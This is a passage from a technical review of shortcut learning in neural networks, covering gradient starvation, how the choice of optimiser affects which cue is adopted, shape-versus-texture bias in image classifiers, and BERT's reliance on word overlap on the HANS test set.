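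Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 100-bit strings. The networks learned FIRST and majority perfectly but failed on parity. The researchers explain the result for FIRST by noting that the theorem applies only to sufficiently long strings, which may be longer than any used in practice.

For a transformer with six layers and a width of 512, the formula requires about 10⁷⁵ strings of sensitivity 0 at length 100, but only about 10³⁰ strings of that length exist. The theorem as stated cannot apply to this network until the strings are longer than about 310 bits, and the true threshold could be much higher.

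The theorem also assumes that layer normalisation can divide by a number arbitrarily close to zero. In practice, software adds a small fixed number to prevent this. Kövér and colleagues proved that, with this addition, a transformer whose outputs must stay a fixed distance from the decision threshold fails on every non-constant function, including majority, once the input is long enough. Since transformers learn many of these functions at ordinary lengths, researchers cannot use the limit for very long inputs to predict which of two learnable cues a network will adopt.

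## The rival account from learning speed

Changing the optimiser can change the cue that a network adopts, and none of the measures discussed so far explains why. According to the learning-speed account, a network adopts whichever cue it learns first, because using that cue soon removes most of the loss, and the remaining gradients are too small to change the weights much. A network could therefore adopt a complex cue over a simple one if the complex cue is faster to learn, for example because it is larger in the input.

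In an early test, *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) trained small networks to sort black-and-white images into three classes. Each class had its own scatter of pixels (even, bunched in the centre or bunched in the corners) and its own combination of plus signs and crosses. Training took about 95 passes through the data when only the scatter predicted the class, and 849 when only the symbols did. A network trained on images with both cues was then 96% accurate on images with only the scatter and 33% accurate, no better than chance, on images with only the symbols. Learning speed on each cue alone predicted which cue the network adopted, but with only two cues, a guess would have been right half the time.

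### Gradient starvation in a model with two weights

A model with two weights illustrates the mechanism. Suppose every training example is a red square, labelled +1, or a blue circle, labelled −1. Colour enters the input as +2 or −2 and shape as +1 or −1, so colour has twice the amplitude. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and predicts +1 if the total is positive. Both weights start at zero.

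The cues always agree, so every example has the same margin $m$, and the logistic loss depends only on that margin:

$$m = 2w_{\text{colour}} + w_{\text{shape}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \ln(1+e^{-m})$$

Gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at these rates:

$$\frac{dw_{\text{colour}}}{dt} = \frac{2}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{dw_{\text{shape}}}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The fraction $1/(1+e^m)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. It appears in both rates, so the colour weight is always twice the shape weight. The margin is therefore $4w_{\text{shape}} + w_{\text{shape}} = 5w_{\text{shape}}$, and colour contributes four fifths of it. On a red circle the two contributions have opposite signs, and the model predicts the label that matches the colour because colour's contribution is larger.

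If shape were the only cue, the margin would equal the shape weight, so at any given margin the shape weight is a fifth of what it would be without colour. The next table compares the two cases after equal training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate).

| Training time | Shape weight, shape alone | Shape weight, with colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.77 |
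| 100 | 4.57 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 1.70 |

The shape weight starts growing at the same rate with or without colour, but it slows down much sooner when colour is present because colour has already reduced the probability of an error. This slowing, called *gradient starvation*, explains why the shape weight stays small, but the preference for colour comes from the amplitudes. A cue's weight grows in proportion to its amplitude, and its contribution is the weight times the amplitude, so doubling the amplitude quadruples the contribution.

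Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term for a slightly different case, in which one feature appears more often than another and slows down learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

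$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening one feature weakens the network's final response to the other. In the two-weight model, a larger colour amplitude leaves a smaller shape weight if weight decay stops the weights from growing forever.

Pezeshki and colleagues also showed the effect in a network with 500 hidden units. The data formed two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes and learned a curved boundary. When the researchers moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, weight decay and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

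Their theorem covers networks so wide that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. Its "features" are the main directions in which the outputs on the training data respond to the weights, not cues that a person would name. In the two-weight model, colour and shape always agree, so by this definition they form a single feature. The theorem therefore does not directly cover a competition between two perfect cues, though the two-weight calculation does.

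### When the faster cue is sometimes wrong

Starvation is incomplete if the faster cue is sometimes wrong. Suppose colour matches the label on only 90% of the examples. A model that uses colour alone does best by giving its prediction a probability of 0.9. The average probability it gives the wrong label is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. This remaining error keeps increasing the weight on a shape cue that always matches the label. If colour is right 99% of the time, the remaining error is only 0.02.

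This fits another result from Wolnitza and Dellen. When they gave 23% of the training images a scatter from the wrong class, a network with 100 hidden units learned both cues. It was 85% accurate on the symbols alone and 77% accurate on the scatter alone.

But a model can also remove the remaining error by memorising the exceptions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed this with a linear model. One of its 300 inputs was a perfect cue with amplitude 1, another was a proxy with amplitude 10 that matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were random noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the proxy matched the label only 10% of the time.

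The model classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%. It used the proxy for most training examples and fitted the others with the noise inputs. The noise differed in new examples, so accuracy was about 90% where the proxy was right and about 30% where it was wrong. Both cues are linear, so the number of straight pieces cannot explain the preference. Puli and colleagues argue more generally that simplicity explains what networks learn early in training but not why they fail to learn a more predictive cue later.

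Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to training's tendency to approach the largest-margin classifier, which Morwani and colleagues also used in their proof. A proxy with amplitude 10 needs only a tenth of the weight that a cue with amplitude 1 needs to produce the same margin. Puli and colleagues proved that the largest-margin classifier relies more on the proxy than on the perfect cue if the proxy is large enough and has few enough exceptions, and there are enough noise inputs.

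This explanation makes it less clear that a network adopts a cue because it learns that cue first. A linear model trained for long enough approaches the same direction from any starting weights, so a head start for one cue eventually makes no difference. Large amplitude makes a cue fast to learn, but it also means the model can use the cue with a small weight. The two-weight model can't be used to separate these effects, because its largest-margin weights are also in the ratio 2 to 1.

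If large margins cause the problem, discouraging them should help. Puli and colleagues tried four loss functions that push all training examples towards the same margin. One was spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs and had been proposed by Pezeshki and colleagues as a remedy for starvation. On photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually matched their type, accuracy on the worst group rose from 70.8% with the ordinary loss to between 75.9% and 80.5%.

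These losses work only if the training data contains exceptions to the proxy. A proxy that is sometimes wrong increases some margins and decreases others, so a model can equalise the margins only by dropping it. If the proxy is always right, the model can have equal margins whichever cue it uses. In the two-weight model, any loss that depends only on the score changes the weights in the ratio 2 to 1. A penalty on large outputs would therefore limit the margin, but colour would still supply four fifths of it.

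### Changing a cue's size but not its rule

The amplification experiments of Hermann and colleagues are the best evidence that something besides complexity affects which cue a network adopts. Amplification was enough to make networks rely too much on the less predictive cue. But multiplying a cue by 64 does not add pieces to its decision boundary, and the program that classifies by it needs at most a different constant. If the cue is a bit, its sensitivity is also unchanged, because flipping the bit still changes the output.

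Versions of the accounts based on linear decodability and noise sensitivity could survive this result, but the same arguments don't help those based on program length or piece count. Making a noise-free cue larger leaves its linear decodability unchanged but increases its variance in the activations, which Lampinen and colleagues had already found to matter. It also reduces sensitivity to noise of a fixed size, because the same disturbance is less likely to reverse a large signal than a small one.

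Object size had the same effect in the experiment with coloured objects. In photographs of birds, Hermann and colleagues made the background less available by masking parts of it, removing its colour, blurring it or adding noise. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird, as did enlarging it.

Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the amplified cue. A small extension of the two-weight model may explain why. In it, each cue passes through two weights in series, all starting at 0.01. Each weight grows in proportion to the other weight in its path, so growth is exponential, with an exponent twice as large for colour as for shape. By the time the product of the two colour weights has grown from 0.0001 to 1, the product of the two shape weights has reached only 0.01. Colour then supplies 99.5% of the margin instead of 80%.

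Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had almost no bias towards amplified cues, whereas networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units were biased towards them. The linear result seems to contradict the two-weight model, but the cues in their experiment were noisy. With noisy cues, one combination predicts the labels best, and a linear model can reach it whatever the amplitudes are. If colour becomes twice as large, halving the colour weight gives the same predictions. In the two-weight model both cues are perfect, so many combinations fit equally well, and the path of training determines which one the model reaches.

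Hermann and colleagues also proved that very wide linear networks are unbiased, but they defined bias by how a small change in a cue's amplitude affects predictions on the training distribution. Their proof assumes very little noise, so the cues almost always agree on that distribution, and changing their relative weights barely affects the predictions. The function in the proof still weights each cue by the square of its amplitude. For equally predictive cues with amplitudes 2 and 1, this gives the same 4-to-1 split as the two-weight model, and the function would classify a red circle by its colour.

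### Shortcuts as the fastest patterns

For large networks, researchers can estimate learning speed from the *neural tangent kernel*. This is a table with an entry for each pair of training examples, giving how much a small training step on one example changes the output on the other. The table has characteristic patterns of outputs across the examples, called eigenfunctions, and each has a number called an eigenvalue. If the kernel stays constant and the loss is the squared error, the error along pattern $i$ shrinks as

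$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalue and $t$ the training time. A pattern with twice the eigenvalue is learned twice as fast.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used this to analyse a linear network trained on clusters of examples. Most examples belonged to clusters in which the proxy matched the label, and a few to clusters in which it did not. The directions of the large clusters had larger eigenvalues, so the network learned them faster. They also had more influence after training had converged. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

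$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. For example, suppose two clusters have centres at distance 1 from zero, and one holds 45% of the data and the other 5%. With no variance, both weights are 1. With a variance of 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05. In this model, a faster pattern therefore has more influence at the end only when the examples within each cluster differ.

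Squared-error loss does not tend to keep increasing the margin, yet the large clusters still dominated. Lim and colleagues also proved that a very strong output penalty makes logistic loss behave like squared-error loss. They conclude that large margins are not the only cause of shortcuts.

They list as a limitation that moving a cluster's centre away from zero increases its eigenvalue but can reduce its final weight. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because the effect on the output is the weight multiplied by the size of the cue, and in their formula this product keeps rising as the centre moves away from zero.

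To apply the idea to real images, Lim and colleagues scored labellings by how well they align with the patterns that have large eigenvalues. On photographs of birds and of celebrities, the shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels. However, they had identified the shortcut labels from a trained network's predictions on the test set. The comparison therefore shows that networks learn labels with high scores, but not that the score could have predicted the choice in advance. Their experiment with a patch in the corner of handwritten digits is better evidence, because they set the patch's size themselves. The patch's score rose as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

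### How the optimiser changes the speeds

A cue's learning speed depends on the optimiser, so the speed account predicts that different optimisers will lead to different choices of cue. In the two-weight model, a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient would move both weights by the same amount at every step. The margin would then be $2w + w = 3w$, and colour would supply two thirds of it instead of four fifths. The model would still follow colour on a red circle, but less strongly.

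Vasudeva and colleagues found a difference in this direction. They trained two-layer networks to tell zeros from ones and twos, with a small red patch on the zeros and a green one on the other digits. When they swapped the patch colours in the test images, networks trained with SGD were 66.6% accurate and those trained with Adam were 86% accurate. On images combining digits and photographs, networks trained with Adam also retained more information about the photograph. After they retrained the last layer on balanced data, accuracy on the worst group was 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam.

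The speed account can also explain the bright-pixel experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues. A single pixel is a small part of the input, so SGD should learn it slowly and rely more on the handwriting, as it did. Muon's updates are more even, so it should learn the pixel faster. SGD should also learn a brighter pixel faster, which fits the reversal the researchers saw when they brightened it.

Muon does not always favour weak cues. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared Muon, Adam and SGD with momentum on several artificial tasks. In one, the label was the majority vote of 17 weak signals, and a single stronger proxy matched the label 90% of the time. In another, the label depended on whether two signals agreed, and the proxy matched the label about 65% of the time. The table gives accuracy on test examples where the proxy was wrong.

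| Optimiser | Majority vote | Agreement of two signals |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 35.7% | 81.7% |
| Adam | 38.3% | 72.3% |
| Muon | 24.7% | 83.4% |

Muon relied most on the proxy in the first task and least in the second. The tasks differ in several ways, including how often the proxy was right, so the table does not show what caused the reversal. The researchers also chose learning rates using data in which the proxy still worked, which would favour settings that rely on it. But the results still rule out a fixed ranking of these optimisers by how much they rely on proxies.

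The second task had three pairs of signals, one of which determined the label in only 10% of the examples. On these examples, Muon was 67.6% accurate and SGD 55.6%. Zhang and Liu then repeated the training with the weights from the random background inputs frozen at their starting values, so the network still received those inputs but could not adjust how it weighted them. Both optimisers improved to between 84% and 85%, and Muon's advantage disappeared. Like the experiment by Puli and colleagues, this suggests that whether a network learns a cue depends partly on what else it can use to fit the labels.

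### Does complexity set the speed?

A defender of one of the complexity measures can accept all this and reply that cues are usually slow to learn because they are complex. Networks would then prefer simple cues because they learn them faster, and the two explanations would be compatible. The high correlation that Marty and colleagues found is consistent with this reply, since prequential code length already measures how many examples a network needs to learn a cue.

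LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a difference in learning speed can come from the rule itself. The label is the XOR of two bits, a third bit usually matches the label, and the remaining bits are random. Every bit has the same amplitude, so the third bit has no advantage in size. But neither XOR bit predicts the label by itself, so early training has much less signal for learning the XOR rule.

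In their two-layer ReLU network, the response to the third bit grows exponentially and soon gives most examples a large margin. Learning then slows, and the response to the XOR bits stays small. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the proxy is right and 0% where it is wrong, even when the network trains on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the proxy.

The nesting experiment by Hermann and colleagues also supports the reply. Nesting makes a cue's rule more complicated, and networks preferred the less nested of two cues with equal amplitudes, so complexity does affect the choice. In the amplification experiments, the preference changed even though the complexity of the rule did not, so other factors must affect it too.

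A stricter claim, that the cue learned first stays dominant, has weaker support. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof assumes that exceptions to the proxy become vanishingly rare as the number of bits grows. Their preliminary experiments suggest that when a constant share of examples contradicts the proxy, the network eventually learns XOR too, while still responding to the proxy. Hermann and Lampinen's networks came to rely less on an unreliable linear cue that they had learned first.

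A network may adopt a new cue even after learning one that is perfectly predictive. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slabs and then added a linear coordinate. The network still adopted the linear coordinate, possibly because that coordinate was much faster to learn from that point.

A better test would remove the difference in speed. Researchers could amplify a complex cue until a network trained on it alone learns it as quickly as a simple one, then train a new network on both cues together. If the new network shows no preference, complexity probably acts through speed. If it still prefers the simple cue, complexity has some additional effect.

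## Shape against texture, and whether the preference comes from the network or the data

The complexity accounts assume that when two cues predict the labels equally well, something about the network determines which one it adopts. The best-studied case is the preference of image networks for texture over shape. The same architecture can prefer either cue depending on its training images, and the preference can also appear or disappear depending on the test, although researchers often describe it as a built-in property of convolutional networks.

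### The cue-conflict images

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, in which a neural network redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects, and the textures from 48 pictures of things like fur or rows of bottles. They kept only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so a failure to recognise those pictures cannot explain a network's choice.

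The networks had trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers grouped these categories into 16 broad ones, such as cat, car and bottle. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the same 16. The table gives each observer's *shape bias*, the share of answers that matched the shape among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

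| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The figure for people's shape preference may be too high. Burgert and colleagues point out that participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

ImageNet is also not a strict competing-cue experiment, because nobody controlled how well each cue predicts the label. Texture alone predicts it fairly well. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels ranked the right category among its top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

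Geirhos and colleagues therefore made texture useless for predicting the label by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and keeping the original label. The patch network's accuracy fell to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81%, although its architecture was the same as before.

### Cropping, blurring and infant vision

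Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They used images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter (shape) or the small one (texture). AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it from fewer examples and in less time. The comparison is unusually fair because both cues use the same 26 letters.

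Researchers usually train networks on random crops of ImageNet photographs, some covering as little as 8% of the image. A small crop of a dog contains fur but often not the dog's outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable cue. Training ResNet-50 on central crops instead raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Other changes to the training images added to this effect. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the second and third columns give shares of all cue-conflict images.

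| ResNet-50 training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent changes | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
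| + longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, so these networks got better at using shape on the test images. But shape bias can also rise without such an improvement. When Hermann and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 to detect how far an image had been rotated, its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training. Its share of shape answers was almost the same (14.2% against 13.5%), and the score rose because texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%.

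Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention made little difference. The shape bias was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% without it.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, produced a larger shift. Their training images began blurred, low in contrast and weak in colour, like an infant's view, and gradually became clearer. Training a ResNet-50 this way on 1.5 million photographs raised its shape bias from 34% to 90%. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard network.

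Of the three changes, contrast had the largest effect. In one version of the method, networks made 85% of their choices by shape with all three changes, 73% with the contrast schedule alone, and 41% with blur alone. The order also mattered, since networks that saw the same levels of degradation in a random order made fewer shape-based choices.

### How much texture the images contain

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, erased the background texture from the images that Geirhos and colleagues had made. Without retraining, the shape bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, and to 87.7% when they also halved the size of the object.

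When they erased the background, the share of answers that matched either cue hardly changed, so shape answers rose from about 14% to 44% of all images. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) made a similar change and found consistent increases across 86 networks. Whether a network is labeled "texture-biased" therefore depends partly on how much of the test image the texture covers.

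Wolff and Wolff also ran competitions in which they controlled the training images. They drew ten features: four colours, three shapes and three textures. A ResNet-18 learned to tell five classes apart, each with its own pair of features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. The test images paired features from different classes.

Wolff and Wolff found that networks preferred features that covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the preferences, much as enlarging one of two coloured objects did for Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues. With size accounted for, the networks showed no strong preference for colour, shape or texture. They relied less on a colour if its hue varied, if it resembled another class's colour, or if it was missing from some training images.

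The results on ten simple drawings show that a convolutional network need not favour texture when shape is also available, though they can't establish that the two cues are equally easy to use in photographs.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network kept when they suppressed one cue, rather than putting cues in conflict. They shuffled the image in a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and in a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the image to grey. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

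| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this reliance. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, came closest to people.

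The same architecture, ResNet-50, relied on different cues when trained on different kinds of image. It relied most on shape in everyday photographs. Removing colour hurt its performance most on many medical images, and it relied more on texture in aerial and satellite images than in the other two domains. This reliance on texture makes sense, since a field or a housing estate has a characteristic texture but no fixed outline.

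The comparison between shape and texture is less secure because the two operations remove different amounts of information. By the researchers' own measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape signal, while the smoothing filter left a much larger share of the texture signal. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the patches.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* tries to put the two operations on a common scale. Its measure starts from a fixed set of image statistics and computes $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an operation is then

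$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

A value of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. The experimenters compared blur, which suppresses texture, with image warping that suppresses shape. When both did equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blur, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

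Matching the damage is an improvement, but it does not settle the dispute. Blur also damages shape. At one representative setting, blur lowered two measures of shape to 79% and 57% of their normal values, while warping left both measures of texture at about 81%. Some of the accuracy lost to blur may therefore come from lost shape. The scale also depends on the chosen image statistics, which may not capture what a network needs.

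### Competition between two perfect cues

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defends the original claim. The main experiment uses squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots, at random sizes and positions. Either cue alone is enough to classify every training image. When Kayyam swapped the textures in the test images, the networks classified them by texture. They also did better on images with only texture than on images with only shape.

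Kayyam concludes that texture bias comes from the architecture. Convolutional layers process small regions, and pooling discards the exact positions that define a global shape. A network modified to keep fewer units active relied more on shape, even though its data and loss function were unchanged. This is good evidence that architecture can matter, but the modification did not help on textured digits or clothes.

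Other details fit the architectural explanation less well. Texture-only images were also consistently easier for the fully connected network in the comparison, which has no built-in preference for small regions. These images were textured from edge to edge, so texture covered more pixels than it had in training. In Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature images, where both cues also predicted every label, shape was easier than texture to decode from the trained networks' representations. Kayyam's stripes and the ten Trifeature patterns both count as "texture", but they may not be equally easy for a network.

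Kim and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement comes from the test. People often disagreed about which texture they saw in Geirhos and colleagues' images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks classified the images using all their categories, they identified the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time.

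Kim and colleagues built a new test from 6,000 images with clearer cues. They score the position of the right category in a network's full ranking, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on, instead of counting only the network's first choice. On this test, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old test.

The old score also gave contradictory results about accuracy. More accurate models tended to prefer texture among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but shape among different architectures trained in the same way. On the new test, more accurate models tended to prefer shape in both comparisons.

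Storing the networks' numbers with less precision exposed another problem with the old test. It showed a growing preference for shape, but the new test showed the networks were getting worse at recognising both cues. A researcher looking only at the old test's ratio could mistake this decline for an improvement.

However, the new test presents each cue in a pure form, so it measures how well a network can use each cue rather than which one it follows when both are present. A ResNet-50 could score 0.49 on the test and still follow texture when the cues conflict. Kayyam's results are therefore compatible with those of Kim and colleagues.

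### Making texture more or less reliable

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* varied how often texture predicts the label. In one experiment, the researchers overlaid one of ten textures on each CIFAR-10 photograph, and the label was always the object. If the texture matches the label with probability $p$ and the $K$ classes are equally common, the texture carries this many bits of information about the label:

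$$I = \log_2 K - \left[\,p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{K-1}{1-p}\,\right]$$

The part in brackets is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the texture.

After this first stage, they trained the networks further on images whose texture always matched the label. The last three columns give the share of conflict images on which the networks followed texture, averaged over two convolutional networks.

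| Texture right in first stage | Information (bits) | After first stage | After 1 more pass | After 48 more passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 | 6.8% | 82.7% | 100% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 29.0% | 94.1% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 55.8% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 75% | 1.72 | 74.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 100% | 3.32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Texture won easily when it predicted the label well, even at 75% accuracy, where the object was the more accurate cue. But the later columns show that early training did not make the preference permanent. A single pass through data with perfect textures removed most of the benefit of the first stage. This result fits Kayyam's prediction that networks will return to texture when the data change, but it also fits the simpler view that networks follow whichever cue their recent training data reward.

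The effect also occurs in networks without convolution. In another experiment, which used artificial shapes and highly predictive textures, a small transformer followed texture on 94% of conflict images, and a small convolutional network did so on 88%.

Degrading the early images did not encourage networks to use shape if the texture still revealed the label. Lu and colleagues found that degraded images did encourage networks to use shape. The results likely differ because low contrast and blur made natural textures less informative, while the overlaid textures remained easy to identify.

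The researchers also trained simple classifiers on fixed representations, including those of several pre-trained networks. As texture went from predicting the label at chance to predicting it perfectly, the share of texture choices rose from 4.9% to 85.5%. When texture was perfectly predictive, strengthening the overlay raised that share from 60% to 90%. Both cues predicted every label throughout this last comparison, so neither predictivity nor a change in the rule can explain the increase.

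### What the complexity measures would have predicted

Counting straight pieces can't usefully predict whether a network will classify ordinary photographs by shape or by texture, because nobody can find the minimum number of pieces each method needs.

Decodability would probably have predicted a preference for shape. Hermann and Lampinen found shape easier to decode than texture in untrained networks, at least on Trifeature. Even after ImageNet training, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith could decode shape from AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. Yet when AlexNet classified cue-conflict images by either shape or texture, it mostly used texture. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to decode than shape (80.9% against 66.2%), which matches its preference for texture.

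Which cue has the shorter description depends on how description length is estimated. Texture might need only a short program, which could count local patterns without finding the object. But AlexNet learned the large letters from fewer examples than the small ones, so prequential code length would probably be shorter for shape on those images. Texture would seem to be the less sensitive cue, because a repeated pattern survives a disturbance to any one patch. None of these researchers measured description length or sensitivity for the two cues in ImageNet.

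Learning speed predicts that whether a network prefers shape or texture will depend on how the training images are prepared. Random crops should favour texture because they hide outlines, and enlarging a cue should favour that cue. Both predictions are right, but they are partly hindsight, since nobody measured how fast the networks learned each cue separately on the same ImageNet photographs.

Most of these experiments changed how well the cues predict the labels. Cropping makes shape less reliable, and repainting makes texture useless. A theory about equally predictive cues does not have to explain those shifts. The stronger evidence against ranking cues by the rule alone comes from cases where both cues remained perfectly predictive, such as the stronger texture overlays, and from Wolff and Wolff's reversal of the sizes of their features. The rule "classify by texture" stayed the same,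 but networks became more or less likely to follow it.

The defender could instead measure each cue's complexity using the network and its training images, as Marty and colleagues did with code length. That could explain a preference that changes with the data. But then nobody could rank shape and texture in advance just by comparing the two rules.

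## Grammar rules against surface heuristics in language models

Linguists can state many rules of grammar exactly, whereas nobody can write down a complete rule for recognising a cat by its shape. Researchers can therefore compare the lengths of two grammar rules without training a network on either, which makes grammar a good subject for testing whether description length predicts which rule a network adopts. Researchers have also repeated training runs many times and found that networks with the same architecture and training examples can adopt different rules.

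### Word overlap and entailment

In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models take a shortcut and answer "yes" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of each hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model using the shortcut would answer "yes" to both.

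Word overlap is a fairly reliable proxy for entailment in MNLI, a standard training set for this task. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs with complete overlap in which the premise entailed the hypothesis and 261 in which it did not, so the proxy was right for 89% of them. About half of the exceptions had a negation only in the premise, such as "I don't care" paired with the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle those with a second shortcut based on negation.

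"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) introduced HANS, a test set built from sentence templates to separate entailment from word overlap. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only half of the premises entail their hypotheses. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, predicted entailment for almost every pair. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on the entailed pairs and mostly below 10% on the others, where guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and the object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

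BERT probably had the information it needed to judge entailment but apparently did not use it. McCoy and colleagues point to an earlier study in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects.

### One hundred runs of BERT

That 0% came from a single training run. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, always from the same pre-trained weights. The runs differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. On new MNLI pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The table shows how much the runs varied on HANS pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

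| Type of pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
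| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
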